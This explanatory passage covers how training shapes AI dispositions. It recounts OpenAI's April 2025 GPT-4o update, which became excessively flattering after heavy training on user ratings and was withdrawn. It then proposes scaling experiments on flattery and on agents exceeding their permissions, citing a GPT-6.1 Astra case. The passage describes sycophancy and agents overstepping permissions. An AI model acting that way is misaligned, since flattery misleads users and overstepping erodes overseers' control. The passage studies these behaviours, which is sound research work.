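Further training can quickly change a model's disposition. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other reward signals that kept flattery in check. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had rated it favourably, then withdrew it a few days later.

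The GPT-4o case supports the view that reward affects dispositions, but one update does not establish a law. The work on reward overoptimisation found smooth curves for average answer quality, so a similar curve for flattery is plausible. A developer could train small models with different weights on user ratings, then predict the rate of flattery at a new weight. In a second experiment, based on the GPT-6.1 Astra case, the developer could vary how strongly training rewards persistence and count how often agents exceed their permissions. If the curve from small models also held for a larger one, the developer could forecast that model's disposition before training it. If the curve differed for each model size, the developer would still have to train and test every new model.
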